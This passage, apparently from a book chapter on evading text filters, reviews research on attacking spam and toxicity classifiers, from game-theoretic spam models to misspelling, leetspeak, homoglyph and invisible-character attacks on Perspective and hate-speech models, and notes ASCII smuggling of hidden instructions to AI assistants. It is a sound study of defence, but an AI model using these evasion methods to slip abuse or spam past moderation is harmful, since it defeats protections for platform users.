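A count of spellings doesn't measure the readers or sales a sender loses with each change. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) includes these costs in a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary can change the features of a spam message, such as its words, but cannot change legitimate mail. It gains when a spam message that would have been blocked is delivered, but each change has a cost. Classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones. Measuring a feature may also have a cost for Classifier, though this is negligible for email.

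If *W*(*x*, *x*′) is the total price of changing message *x* into *x*′, and Δ*U* is the gain from delivery, Adversary looks for the cheapest *x*′ that the filter accepts and sends it only if

*W*(*x*, *x*′) < Δ*U*

Otherwise it sends the original. A spammer will not go on altering a message until it no longer sells anything.

The paper works this out for naive Bayes filters, which treat each word as independent evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplied odds into a sum. A blocked message's sum exceeds the threshold by some gap, and Adversary wants the lowest-cost set of changes that closes it. In the "Viagra" example, the gap is 2.4. A new spelling of "Viagra" lowers the sum by 4.6, while disguising the .7 word lowers it by only 1.3. Finding the lowest-cost set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but rounding the logarithms allows a quick and close approximation.

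Classifier can then allow for the alterations. For each incoming message *x*′ it works out which spam messages Adversary would have sent in that form, and adds up their original probabilities:

P_A(*x*′ | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over every *x* that Adversary would send as *x*′

This calculation rests on five assumptions:

- Both players know all the costs and gains, and the probabilities that the original filter has learned.
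- Adversary believes that Classifier is still using the ordinary filter.
- Classifier assumes that Adversary plays its best strategy against that filter.
- Nobody has tampered with the training mail.
- Changes have positive prices, and making a change in two steps never costs less than making it directly.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. Adversary gained 20 units for each spam delivered and lost 1 unit for each word added or replaced with a synonym. In a separate test, it lost 0.1 units for each character added. The results below are for the setting in which blocking a legitimate message was ten times as bad as missing a spam.

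| Adversary's options | Spams missed by the ordinary filter | Spams missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 of 481 | Not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adjusted filter also blocked no legitimate messages in the tests with added words, while the ordinary filter blocked two. An Adversary that follows this strategy rarely sends obvious spam unaltered, so Classifier could let through some legitimate messages that looked like obvious spam.

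These are impressive recoveries, but the filter had an exact model of the attacker's behavior, and the attacker never noticed that the filter had adjusted. Lowd and Meek, who worked on the same problem a year later, called these assumptions unrealistic. The tests also didn't include misspellings. All the added words and synonyms came from the filter's existing vocabulary, so the tests don't show how well the method would work on tokens outside it.

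Dalvi and colleagues also asked whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve by changing its own strategy alone. They state that one always exists if every possible rewriting of a message either costs one unit or is impossible, and that it can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. This result is of limited use because that number grows exponentially with the number of features, and both players would need the exact probability of every message. For other costs, they leave open whether an equilibrium exists and consider computing one generally intractable.

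In a simulation with repeated rounds of added words, the players never reached an equilibrium. Adversary added the words most indicative of legitimate mail, Classifier learned to discount them, and Adversary switched to others. Because legitimate mail still contained the abandoned words, they became useful again and Adversary went back to them. An abandoned misspelling can't recover this way because legitimate mail doesn't contain it. If the filter stops using old mail, the misspelling can at best become unfamiliar again.

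### What an attacker can learn from queries

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, can submit messages with any combination of features, and sees only whether each is blocked or accepted. The attacker tries to find an accepted message as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch, using a number of queries that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the size of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages.

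Linear filters, such as naive Bayes, add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous and each has its own cost per unit of change, the attacker can find an accepted message whose cost is as close to the minimum as desired. Most spam filters instead record whether a word is present, and the result for them is weaker. If every change costs the same, the attacker can always find an accepted message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

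The method starts from the accepted message and moves it towards the ideal one by repeatedly trying to undo a change or replace two changes with a single different one. It keeps each result that the filter still accepts. It never needs to learn the filter's weights. This helps the attacker, because Lowd and Meek also proved that determining whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete.

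Lowd and Meek's guarantee for filters based on the presence of words assumes that every word costs the sender the same to change. This matters for spam because, as they note, removing the product's name would normally cost a seller more than removing most other words.

They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which fits its weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, attacks on the naive Bayes filter took a median of 261,000 queries and required adding or disguising a median of 23 words. For maximum entropy, the medians were 119,000 queries and 10 words. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the median number of queries to 25,000 for naive Bayes and 10,000 for maximum entropy, but required a few more changes. The number of changes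 was never more than 1.5 times the minimum. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a usable starting point, which were 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

In this model, disguising a word deletes it from the list of features. The misspelling that replaces it carries no weight, as if it were always new to the filter. Graham's objection therefore doesn't arise, because the filter never retrains. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge gained from a filter would still be useful after retraining.

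### Adding harmless words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek used the Hotmail data to measure how many harmless words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered. They set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling errors.

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, perhaps because so many spammers were already adding them. Words that were more common in news articles or online discussions than in spam worked much better, and choosing them required no access to the filter. An attacker who could send test messages did better still. The test started with a message that was only just blocked and added one dictionary word at a time, so any word that got the message accepted was a good one. A longer version of the test found the strongest good words by comparing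 them with bad ones.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, best source for each filter | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| First good words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Strongest words found by testing | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

Whether the queries are worth sending depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. This is another advantage of Graham's personal filters. Graham-Cumming needed 10,000 messages to find a small set of words that worked against a single user, and he relied on hidden images to detect when the user opened a message, so blocking remote images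 would have stopped him.

Results also vary between filters. When Wittel and Wu added 100 common English words to a very short spam, SpamBayes accepted 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate. After they trained SpamBayes on the original spam, it still accepted 735. Another filter, CRM114, accepted none. Critics objected that the test messages had hardly any headers, which most such filters use as evidence.

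Retraining on the altered messages was far more effective. In Lowd and Meek's preliminary experiments, adding words found by testing reduced the amount of spam blocked by 62.5% to 99.9%, depending on the filter and the attack. They then retrained the filters with extra weight on 5,000 messages, in which the spam contained added words. After retraining, the amount of spam each filter blocked was at most 0.15% lower than before the attack. The defence works only if operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek assumed but did not test.

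Retraining can also make a filter flag legitimate mail, because legitimate senders also use the added words. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Retraining on "V1agra" carries much less of this risk, because legitimate senders rarely use that spelling.

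## Records from email filtering, 2003 to 2026

Graham argued that a reused misspelling gives spam away. If he was right, spammers should have used fewer odd spellings once filters began to learn them. Several large collections of real spam allow a partial check. They show how often senders used a trick, but rarely whether it got a message through. Testing that would require running the same message through the same filter with and without the trick.

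Most of these collections come from spam traps, also called honeypots, which are email addresses that no real person uses. Nearly everything that reaches a trap is spam, and the owner keeps all of it, including mail that a filter would have stopped. A trick may be common in a trap because it works, because the spammer wrongly believes it works, or because the spammer's software applies it by default.

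### Traps and volunteers, 2003 to 2004

In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) analysed 28 million messages that the security company Sophos had collected through its network of spam traps from July 2003 to April 2004. Graham-Cumming, by then research director of Sophos's anti-spam group, worked out what share of each month's spam used tricks from the catalogue he had begun in 2003. He recalled in Virus Bulletin's *SPUTR* (2006) that he had to write his own code to identify the tricks.

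About 80% of the spam used at least one trick. The share without any rose but stayed below a quarter in every month. HTML comments placed inside words declined over the ten months and never appeared in more than 30% of a month's spam. "Invisible ink", harmless words in the same colour as the background, remained popular. About 10% of spam disguised its web addresses, and about 20% used simple visible tricks, such as putting asterisks or spaces between letters or adding accents to them. Many of the tricks relied on HTML, so the 80% figure is a poor measure of how common leetspeak and similar spellings were.

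Spammers also altered tricks that filters had begun to recognise. A filter can find invisible ink by comparing the colour codes of the text and the background. But Internet Explorer accepted malformed codes and treated any character that was not a hexadecimal digit as zero, so a spammer could write the same colour in many ways. Other spammers split words with a nonexistent, zero-width image, which has the same effect as an HTML comment, so the decline of HTML comments doesn't mean that spammers had stopped splitting words.

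In 2003 Graham-Cumming predicted that spam would become simpler. A year later he thought this was happening, but more slowly than he had expected, and that some spammers had realised that tricks made their mail easier to spot. The rise in trick-free spam is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. His code counted a message as trick-free if it found none of the tricks it was written to detect, so a spammer who switched to a new trick would have raised the trick-free share. He also counted messages, not senders, so one large sender with new software could have changed a monthly figure.

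At Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, however, the average number of tricks per spam rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004. The figures come from a study that Geoff Hulten of Microsoft presented, described in conference notes published by Apache (2004), the foundation behind SpamAssassin. Volunteers labelled random samples of their own mail as spam or good, and Hulten compared two sets of spam collected about a year apart. By 2004, 20% of spam obscured words, which is close to Graham-Cumming's figure for simple tricks, although the two categories may not match.

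Both trends can be true at once, because the average can rise if spammers who rely on tricks add more of them, even while others stop using tricks. Hotmail was also an unusually good target for fine-tuning, because a spammer could open an account there and test messages before a large mailing, which a spam trap doesn't allow.

The Hotmail data also contain an unusually clear example of spammers responding to a filter. In 2003, about 5% of Hotmail's spam had ordinary letters written as numeric HTML codes, which a mail program turns back into letters. Legitimate mail rarely contains these codes, so they were easy to detect. Spammers stopped using them soon after filters began checking for them, and the share fell to zero by 2004. Over the same period, the share of spam with words split by comments or other HTML tags rose from 7% to 15%. That trick has many variants, some of which are hard to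 detect.

### What SpamAssassin's rules show

Researchers can also use SpamAssassin's hand-written rules to measure how spam changed. Each rule tests for one feature, such as "Viagra" with its letters in the wrong order, and adds points to the message's score. A total of 5 or more usually means spam. Running the rules over an archive shows in which months each feature was common.

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Calton Pu and Steve Webb sorted the graphs for 495 rules into three patterns. A feature was "extinct" if it fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and "co-existing" if spammers were still using it at the end although filters could detect it. The third pattern, "complex", covered mixed or highly variable graphs. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 spams that reached South African mail servers between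 2003 and 2007.

| Pattern | Rules in Pu and Webb's study | Rules in Irwin and Friedman's study |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Co-existing | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

Both studies found that about half the features died out, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting the graphs, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, and they used a newer version of SpamAssassin that kept only 383 of the previous version's 795 rules. Their method counts a feature as extinct if it was absent nearly all the time, so some of the "extinct" features may never have been common. Most rules also matched less than 10% of the mail, so the share of rules that died out does not show how much of the spam they matched.

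Neither study could show whether the filters had caused the extinctions. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues approached that question in a 2010 paper, *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam-trap messages from 1998 to 2010, and compared how each release classified spam sent before and after it came out. They switched off every rule that consulted blacklists or other outside data, because old copies of that data no longer existed.

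Each release's new rules matched the most spam at about the time of that release and less in later years. The only exception was the 2009 release, which was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted. Most individual features also became rarer once a rule existed for them, but some became more common.

| Feature | Release that added the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
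| Fake message number in the style of Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ending in digits | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a numeric address as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Few of these features are text perturbations. The closest is the use of illegal characters in the subject line, meaning characters outside basic Latin that the sender has not encoded as email requires. Their use dipped after the rule appeared, then rose, and did not fall again until after 2008. Five of the ten persistent features that Guerra and colleagues list concern the name that a sending computer gives when it connects to a mail server. These features probably persisted because much spam came from hijacked home computers, and a spammer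 could not change those computers' names as easily as a subject line in capitals.

The timing does not always support the idea that a new rule drove a trick out. Pu and Webb found that HTML tricks for hiding words increased in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year, and they credited filters for the decline. Guerra and colleagues agreed, citing the rules against these tricks that SpamAssassin added in its June 2004 release. But the decline had begun about six months before that release. Other filters may have started it, since Graham-Cumming had described such tricks publicly in early 2003. More generally, developers write a rule when a trick is common, and a trick at its peak will probably become rarer whether or not spammers notice the rule.

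Newer releases were not always better at recognising older spam. For each message, Guerra and colleagues looked for the release with the most matching rules. Apart from the 2002 release, which had no predecessor in the comparison, every release did best on spam from the year before it came out. The 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam of 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam of 2007. The 2009 release would also have been the best match for some earlier years, but not for 2006. In 2010 more than 15% of spam still matched the 2007 release best, and the share was growing. Guerra and colleagues suspected that spammers had returned to a tactic that was covered less well by the newer release, which had dropped 253 of its predecessor's rules.

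They also grouped the messages by which releases would have flagged them:

- 41% were spam that every release detected fairly well, from 57% of the group with the 2002 release to 97% with the 2009 release. Guerra and colleagues suppose that much of it used words such as "Viagra" without any disguise.
- 36% mostly got past the releases of 2002 to 2005, but the two newest caught at least 99% of them.
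- 12% got past nearly everything except the 2009 release.
- 11% gave every release trouble. The 2007 release caught a third of them and the 2009 release practically none.

Most messages in that last group date from before 2002. Guerra and colleagues think that an even older release probably caught such messages, and that the developers saw no need to cover them once they became rare. If so, spammers could reuse old tricks when a filter's developers discard old rules to keep it manageable.

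The study switched off SpamAssassin's blacklists, but the threshold of 5 assumes that they contribute points. Misses therefore look more common than they were, and these percentages are not delivery rates. The archive contained only spam, so the study could not measure false positives.

Messages that every release caught still made up about 20% of spam at the end of the study. Some senders may have been using old bulk-mail software, and others may have thought the old methods still worked. Guerra and colleagues also cite a 2004 analysis of 2,500 spam messages in which T. Sullivan concluded that spam changes slowly. A component that stayed constant over time carried 70% of the information in the SpamAssassin results, and one that changed with time carried 16%. Many spammers were evidently slow to adapt, which fits poorly with theoretical models in which the sender always uses the best available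 strategy.

### Signals outside the wording

By 2004 the better email filters no longer depended mainly on wording. Graham-Cumming listed four methods as the most effective: sender blacklists, checks on where links lead, shared fingerprints of bulk messages, and filters that learn from examples. He thought filters that look for known spam phrases were weak and easy to get around.

Sender reputation starts with the network address of the computer that delivers the message. That computer has to hold a two-way exchange with the receiving server, so its address is hard to fake. The receiving server can look up what the address has sent before and refuse the connection without reading the message, so writing "V1agra" instead of "Viagra" does not help a spammer pass this check. Postini, a filtering company, said in ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo* (2004) that it blocked 53% of its 400 million daily connections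 before evaluating any content. This is the vendor's figure for its own service, and it does not show how much legitimate mail was refused.

In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster studied the origins and routes of more than 10 million spams that one trap received over 18 months. Feamster explained the reasoning in a 2006 Georgia Tech announcement, saying "it's harder for spammers to change network-level properties" than to change the content. Spammers still obtained clean addresses by renting hijacked computers, and a blacklist can block innocent senders who share an address with a spammer.

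Links are useful to a filter because a seller or fraudster usually needs the reader to visit a website. A person can read "p4ypal" as "paypal", but a link works only if its address is exact, so a filter can compare the address with a list of known bad sites. Spammers responded by registering new domains and by adding links to respectable sites. Hulten found no such added links in Hotmail's spam from 2003, but found them in 10% of its spam by 2004.

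Authentication lets the receiving server check whether a message comes from the domain it names. The domain's owner publishes a list of permitted servers, or a key for verifying a digital signature on each message. A spammer can pass this check by registering a domain and setting it up correctly, so passing does not prove that the sender is honest. Authentication does stop the spammer from using a bank's domain, and it lets a filter build a history for each domain.

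Together, these signals make misspellings less effective, since a filter can block a message for its bad sending address and blocklisted link, however its words are spelled.

### Invisible characters in loan offers, 2026

In September, Microsoft (2026) described a large-scale phishing campaign whose emails offered business funding and credit lines. The sender had inserted an invisible character into words such as "funding" so that a filter would process them as separate pieces, like "fun" and "ding".

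The character came from Unicode's tags block, a set of invisible code points that duplicates the basic Latin characters. The block was meant for marking the language of a text, a use now largely obsolete. It became well known again around 2025 because researchers showed that it could hide instructions to an AI assistant inside an ordinary-looking document, a technique they called ASCII smuggling. Microsoft was searching email for such instructions when it found the campaign.

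The first version of Microsoft's search flagged every message with a character from Unicode's tag block, including messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which are encoded with tag characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, the remaining matches were mostly harmless, such as mail from security gateways and from researchers testing the characters, but the daily count then rose sharply.

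| Date in 2026 | Messages that matched the search |
|---|---|
| 8 February | About 21,000 |
| 9 February | Over 1.3 million |
| 11 February | Over 2.3 million |
| 26 February | 2.37 million, the highest daily count |
| Late March | About 80% fewer on each weekday |
| After 15 May | Sharp drop, with a small remainder until mid-June |

The campaign almost stopped at weekends, but this does not explain the jump, because the counts had also been low during the week before Sunday 8 February. The messages Microsoft examined contained only a single tag character, used as a separator, and no instructions to an AI system.

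On 9 February the mail came from 148 sender domains with finance-themed names. The most common one appeared on 30,442 messages, and the names of the top twenty were combinations of 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian". Domains of this type accounted for about 96% of the mail that matched the search.

The sender also exploited the reputation of ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service that replaces the links in a message with links to its own tracking sites. Mail sent through the service reached recipients' filters from established servers, with working authentication and links to a known company. But using ActiveCampaign also made the campaign easy to trace. In two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% of the mail came from one block of 256 network addresses. Microsoft warned that legitimate newsletters come from the same block, so a filter could not refuse everything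 from it without losing those too.

Microsoft reports that parts of its filter that did not depend on detecting the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These parts included the reputations of senders, network addresses and links, authentication checks, and machine-learning classifiers for spam and phishing. Some of those classifiers may well use the text, so the figure does not show how much detection depended on wording rather than other signals. Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of a message and read the visible words from it, so invisible characters do not affect the result.

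Microsoft sells the filter it is reporting on, and nobody outside the company has checked the figure. "Flagged" is also vaguer than "blocked" because it doesn't specify where the message ended up. Even at 99%, the other parts of the filter could have missed up to about 24,000 messages on the busiest day, though the search for tag characters may have caught some or all of them.

It is unknown whether the invisible characters helped the sender. Microsoft published no delivery rate for the same emails without them, and its data cover only its own customers, while the sender may have been targeting other companies' filters. The sender used the characters for three months, which suggests that the sender either saw some benefit or never checked for one. The wider campaign, which the security company Fortra had already documented, began before the sender adopted the characters and continued after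 they had largely disappeared.

ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system classifies messages the same way with or without invisible characters, and that it treats heavy use of them as suspicious. The system could still have accepted both versions, and the campaign ran through ActiveCampaign's service for months.

The characters made the emails easier to recognise for filters that looked for them, as Graham had found with "V1agra". Microsoft calls the characters a strong warning sign because they rarely appear in ordinary mail.

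### Why comment filters have fewer signals

A filter for website comments lacks most of this evidence. The platform's own site or app delivers every comment, so the filter has no outside mail server's history to check and no sender domain to authenticate. Logging in shows which account wrote the comment, but a new account is often free and has no history.

Links and volume are also less useful for detecting insults than for detecting spam. A fraudulent loan offer has to lead the reader somewhere and must reach many people to make money. An insult needs no link, and its writer may post it once, to one person, so a filter may have no web address to look up and no near-identical copies to compare.

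Platforms have information besides a comment's text, such as the age of the account, earlier violations and user complaints, but they may send only the text to a toxicity classifier that runs as a separate online service. The score then depends entirely on the wording, so one altered word can matter much more than it would in an email. Comments that advertise a website are closer to email spam, since they need a working link and often appear in many copies.

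## Controlled tests on toxicity and spam classifiers

Since 2017, researchers have tested toxicity classifiers and SMS spam filters by running the same text through each one with and without a disguise, a comparison that spam archives lack. Most of these tests give the filter only the text, so any change in score must come from the altered spelling or encoding.

### Nine phrases on Perspective

Google and its sister company Jigsaw created Perspective, an online service that scores the toxicity of comments. To train it, they had panels of ten people rate millions of comments from publishers on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". They counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. In early 2017 a demonstration website let anyone type in a phrase and see its score. The New York Times was planning to use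 Perspective to screen readers' comments first, with human moderators checking those it flagged.

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Perspective on 24 February 2017 for *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine toxic phrases that Perspective's website offered as samples and altered the abusive words by hand. The phrases' toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. Gröndahl and colleagues entered the same altered phrases in 2018 and got much higher scores, from 38% to 94%.

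| Altered words in the phrase | Original, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Original, 2018 | Altered, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 84% | 20% | 95% | 94% |
| st.upid | 86% | 2% | 92% | 38% |
| i.diots, un.educated | 90% | 15% | 98% | 79% |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 80% | 17% | 95% | 90% |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 91% | 11% | 97% | 53% |
| stuipd | 89% | 17% | 88% | 82% |
| id.iots | 90% | 12% | 99% | 70% |
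| mo.ron | 80% | 13% | 96% | 64% |
| S c r e w | 79% | 17% | 90% | 78% |

On average, the changes cut a phrase's score from 85% to 14% in 2017, but only from 94% to 72% in 2018. Google had evidently updated the model, though the improvement was uneven. Repeating a letter or swapping a pair of letters now lowered a phrase's score by 1 to 6 points, while the five phrases altered only with full stops still lost between 19 and 54 points. One of those five scored 38%, and Perspective labelled scores below 40% "unlikely to be considered toxic". The improvement may also be smaller than these results suggest, because the nine phrases had been public for a year and Google could have trained the model on them or on similar examples.

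The 2017 scores show what a person could find by trial and error, not the effect of an ordinary typing error. Hosseini and colleagues observed that Perspective was somewhat robust when they altered toxic words at random, and that it gave most misspelled or meaningless words a score of 34%, a mildly innocent default like the .4 that Graham's email filter gave to unseen words. But they chose their changes to illustrate different kinds of error and did not look for the lowest possible score.

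They also found that a change that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on that word in another. A sender could therefore build a dictionary of effective misspellings and reuse it without further testing. A filter that keeps learning can learn to catch reused misspellings, as happened with "V1agra", but the dictionary stays useful as long as the model doesn't change.

Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the same nine phrases, mostly by inserting "not", the scores stayed between 65% and 84%, even for a sentence saying that someone was not an idiot. In 2018 Gröndahl and colleagues added a common swear word to "I love you", and the score rose from 2% to 77%. Both results suggest that the score depended much more on a few words than on what the sentence meant, which would explain why disguising one or two words lowered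 it so far.

Perspective API is still running in October 2026, but its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and rules out direct help with moving to a replacement. Researchers will also lose a tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats it as measurement infrastructure for work on language processing, computational social science and the evaluation of language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the Discourse forum software, one user suggested switching to general-purpose language models and another agreed.

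### Seven hate-speech models and six attacks

Testing nine phrases on one commercial service can't establish which kinds of classifier are most vulnerable. Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech models from four earlier papers and ran six automatic attacks on each. Two of the models used sequences of one to five characters as input and were trained on Wikipedia comments, some of which annotators had marked as personal attacks. The other five used words as input and were trained on tweets.

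They measured the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful texts that the model flags).

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that finds no hateful texts. A model can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, because its precision would be poor.

Suppose a test contains 100 hateful texts, and a model flags 76 of them along with 24 harmless ones. Precision, recall and F1 are all .76. An attack then disguises the hateful texts, and the model flags only 6 of them. The harmless texts have not changed, so the model still flags the same 24. Precision is now 6 ÷ 30, or .20, recall is .06, and F1 is .09.

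When the attack replaced letters with digits, the score of one of the word models fell from .76 to .09, and that of a character model fell from .75 to .61. If the character model's precision and recall were equal before the attack, it went from finding 75 of every 100 hateful texts to finding about 55.

| Model | Unaltered | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words appended | Non-hateful words appended |
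|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, regression | .75 | .60 | .61 | .75 | .54 | .48 | .47 |
| Characters, neural network | .75 | .55 | .59 | .75 | .56 | .50 | .48 |
| Words, network A, hateful tweets | .43 | .31 | .00 | .04 | .00 | .04 | .01 |
| Words, network A, racist or sexist tweets | .76 | .27 | .09 | .43 | .00 | .64 | .50 |
| Words, network A, tweets about refugees and Muslims | .69 | .23 | .03 | .08 | .00 | .18 | .14 |
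| Words, network B, racist or sexist tweets | .70 | .40 | .19 | .42 | .00 | .27 | .15 |
| Words, regression, hateful and offensive tweets | .50 | .30 | .04 | .18 | .01 | .48 | .45 |

Removing the spaces reduced every word model's score to .01 or less, because a whole comment became a single unknown token. The character models' scores fell much less. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that they fell at all because some of the models' most useful character runs include the space at the start or end of a word. Adding spaces did not lower the character models' scores, since it leaves most short runs intact.

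At least one of the word models, the version of network A trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims, had learned to associate the token for unknown words with harmless tweets. This model had seemed unusually good at telling offensive tweets from hateful ones, but its small vocabulary lacked, on average, over 40% of the words in the offensive ones. Writing an insult in leetspeak therefore removed evidence of hate and also gave the model evidence that the tweet was harmless.

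Appending words was the most damaging attack on the character models. The program added between 10 and 50 words to each text, and the harmless character sequences in those words outweighed the hateful ones. The attack barely affected the last model in the table, which sorts tweets into three classes. Most of its non-hateful training tweets were offensive, so adding ordinary words didn't make a hateful tweet look more like them.

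The word and character models differed in their training data, which weakens the comparison between them. Both character models tested learned from Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, while all the word models learned from tweets, which averaged 20. The training data mattered, since added spaces reduced network A's score from .76 to .43 with one set of tweets and from .69 to .08 with another. Even so, the gap between word and character models is very wide for leetspeak and missing spaces, where the choice of words or characters as tokens gives a good reason to expect a gap.

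Character models did better here, the opposite of what Pruthi and colleagues found. This may be because Pruthi and colleagues' program searched for the most damaging misspellings, while Gröndahl and colleagues changed the text without querying the model.

The starting scores are also favourable to the models, because each model was tested on the kind of text it had trained on. Without any attack, a character model trained on Wikipedia comments scored .86 on other Wikipedia comments but between .24 and .50 on three sets of tweets. These figures average F1 over hateful and harmless texts, so they are not comparable with those in the table. A platform that used such a model on unfamiliar material could miss a lot of undisguised abuse.

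Gröndahl and colleagues finally combined two attacks by removing all the spaces and appending the word "love". This gave the word models one token they recognised, which pushed them towards classifying the text as harmless. The scores of all five word models fell to .01 or less, and those of the character models fell to .52 and .55. In 2018 Perspective handled most of the previous year's changes fairly well, but it failed on this combination, scoring the nine phrases from 2017 between 15% and 37%.

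### From trial and error to automated search

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) notes that the first attack on Perspective followed no calculated method. By the time of the survey, attackers were using programs to find changes that would fool a model. HotFlip (2018) uses a model's gradients to choose which character to change, so it needs access to the model's internals. DeepWordBug (2018) needs only the model's outputs. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), DeepWordBug swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts characters, while TextBugger (2019) can also insert spaces, use visually similar characters or replace a word with a synonym. ToxicTrap, presented in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, applied automated search specifically to toxicity classifiers.

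Boucher and colleagues used differential evolution, a general optimisation method, to search for changes that readers would not see. Each candidate was one way of altering a sentence. The program began with 32 random candidates and obtained the classifier's score for each. It then repeatedly combined candidates to make new ones, keeping a new candidate only if it did at least as well as the one it would replace. After at most ten rounds, it returned the best candidate. Each search scored roughly 350 versions of a sentence, and was repeated for each kind of change and each budget.

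The tests allowed between zero and five changes. Each change inserted an invisible character, replaced a letter with a homoglyph, reversed the stored order of two neighbouring characters, or inserted a character and a backspace that hides it.

They first attacked a toxicity classifier published by IBM, using 250 sentences from Wikipedia comments, all labelled toxic by annotators. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced its performance by up to 75%. That figure is the worst result across those attacks and budgets, so it doesn't show their typical effect.

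Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's model. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained such characters, but they think it more likely that the tokenizer discards them before the text reaches the model. They got the same result with a model that labels emotions and one that finds names. Whether invisible characters reach a model can therefore depend on tokenization, a step that most users never see.

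The researchers repeated the experiment on Perspective with 50 sentences. Every system they tested, including Perspective and the commercial translators from Google and Microsoft, was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. The paper also compared the hidden changes with older, visible attacks such as TextBugger and DeepWordBug, using a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With up to ten changes allowed, the hidden attacks were about as effective as the visible ones.

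### Queries, samples and readers

These attackers had an advantage because they could test their text repeatedly. Hosseini and colleagues saw a score for every attempt on the demonstration website, and Boucher and colleagues allowed themselves unlimited queries. Someone posting abuse on a real platform may learn only whether the post stayed up, and could lose their account long before the 350th attempt.

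Hiding the score may not help much by itself. In one experiment, Boucher and colleagues tried to push the sentence-comparison model towards a chosen answer. With a budget of five, the attack succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when the program had access to the model's probabilities, and up to 79.6% when it had only the final answer. But the attacker could try as often as needed, so the experiment does not show what a limit on attempts would achieve.

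There is also some evidence that attacks built against a substitute model carry over to other models. Sentences that Boucher and colleagues altered to attack Google's translator also damaged the output of Microsoft's, and vice versa. But translation is a different task from detecting toxicity, and each test used just 20 sentences.

Small samples limit the precision of the results. If half of 50 sentences escape detection, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 250 sentences. These margins assume a random sample, but the nine phrases tested on Perspective were hand-picked samples from a demonstration page, so a margin of error would mean little for them.

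None of these researchers checked with readers that the altered texts kept their meaning. Hosseini and colleagues assumed they did, which is reasonable for "idiiot". Gröndahl and colleagues relied on earlier findings about reading, although they altered words throughout a text. The assumption is safest for Boucher and colleagues, because software that follows the Unicode standard should display their altered sentences exactly like the originals, except for those with homoglyphs, whose appearance depends on the font.

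All the attacks also targeted a fixed model, which could not learn the altered spellings as Graham's filter would have. The retest of Perspective is a rare case in which the same changes were tried on a later version of the same service.

### Spam filters on real phones, 2026

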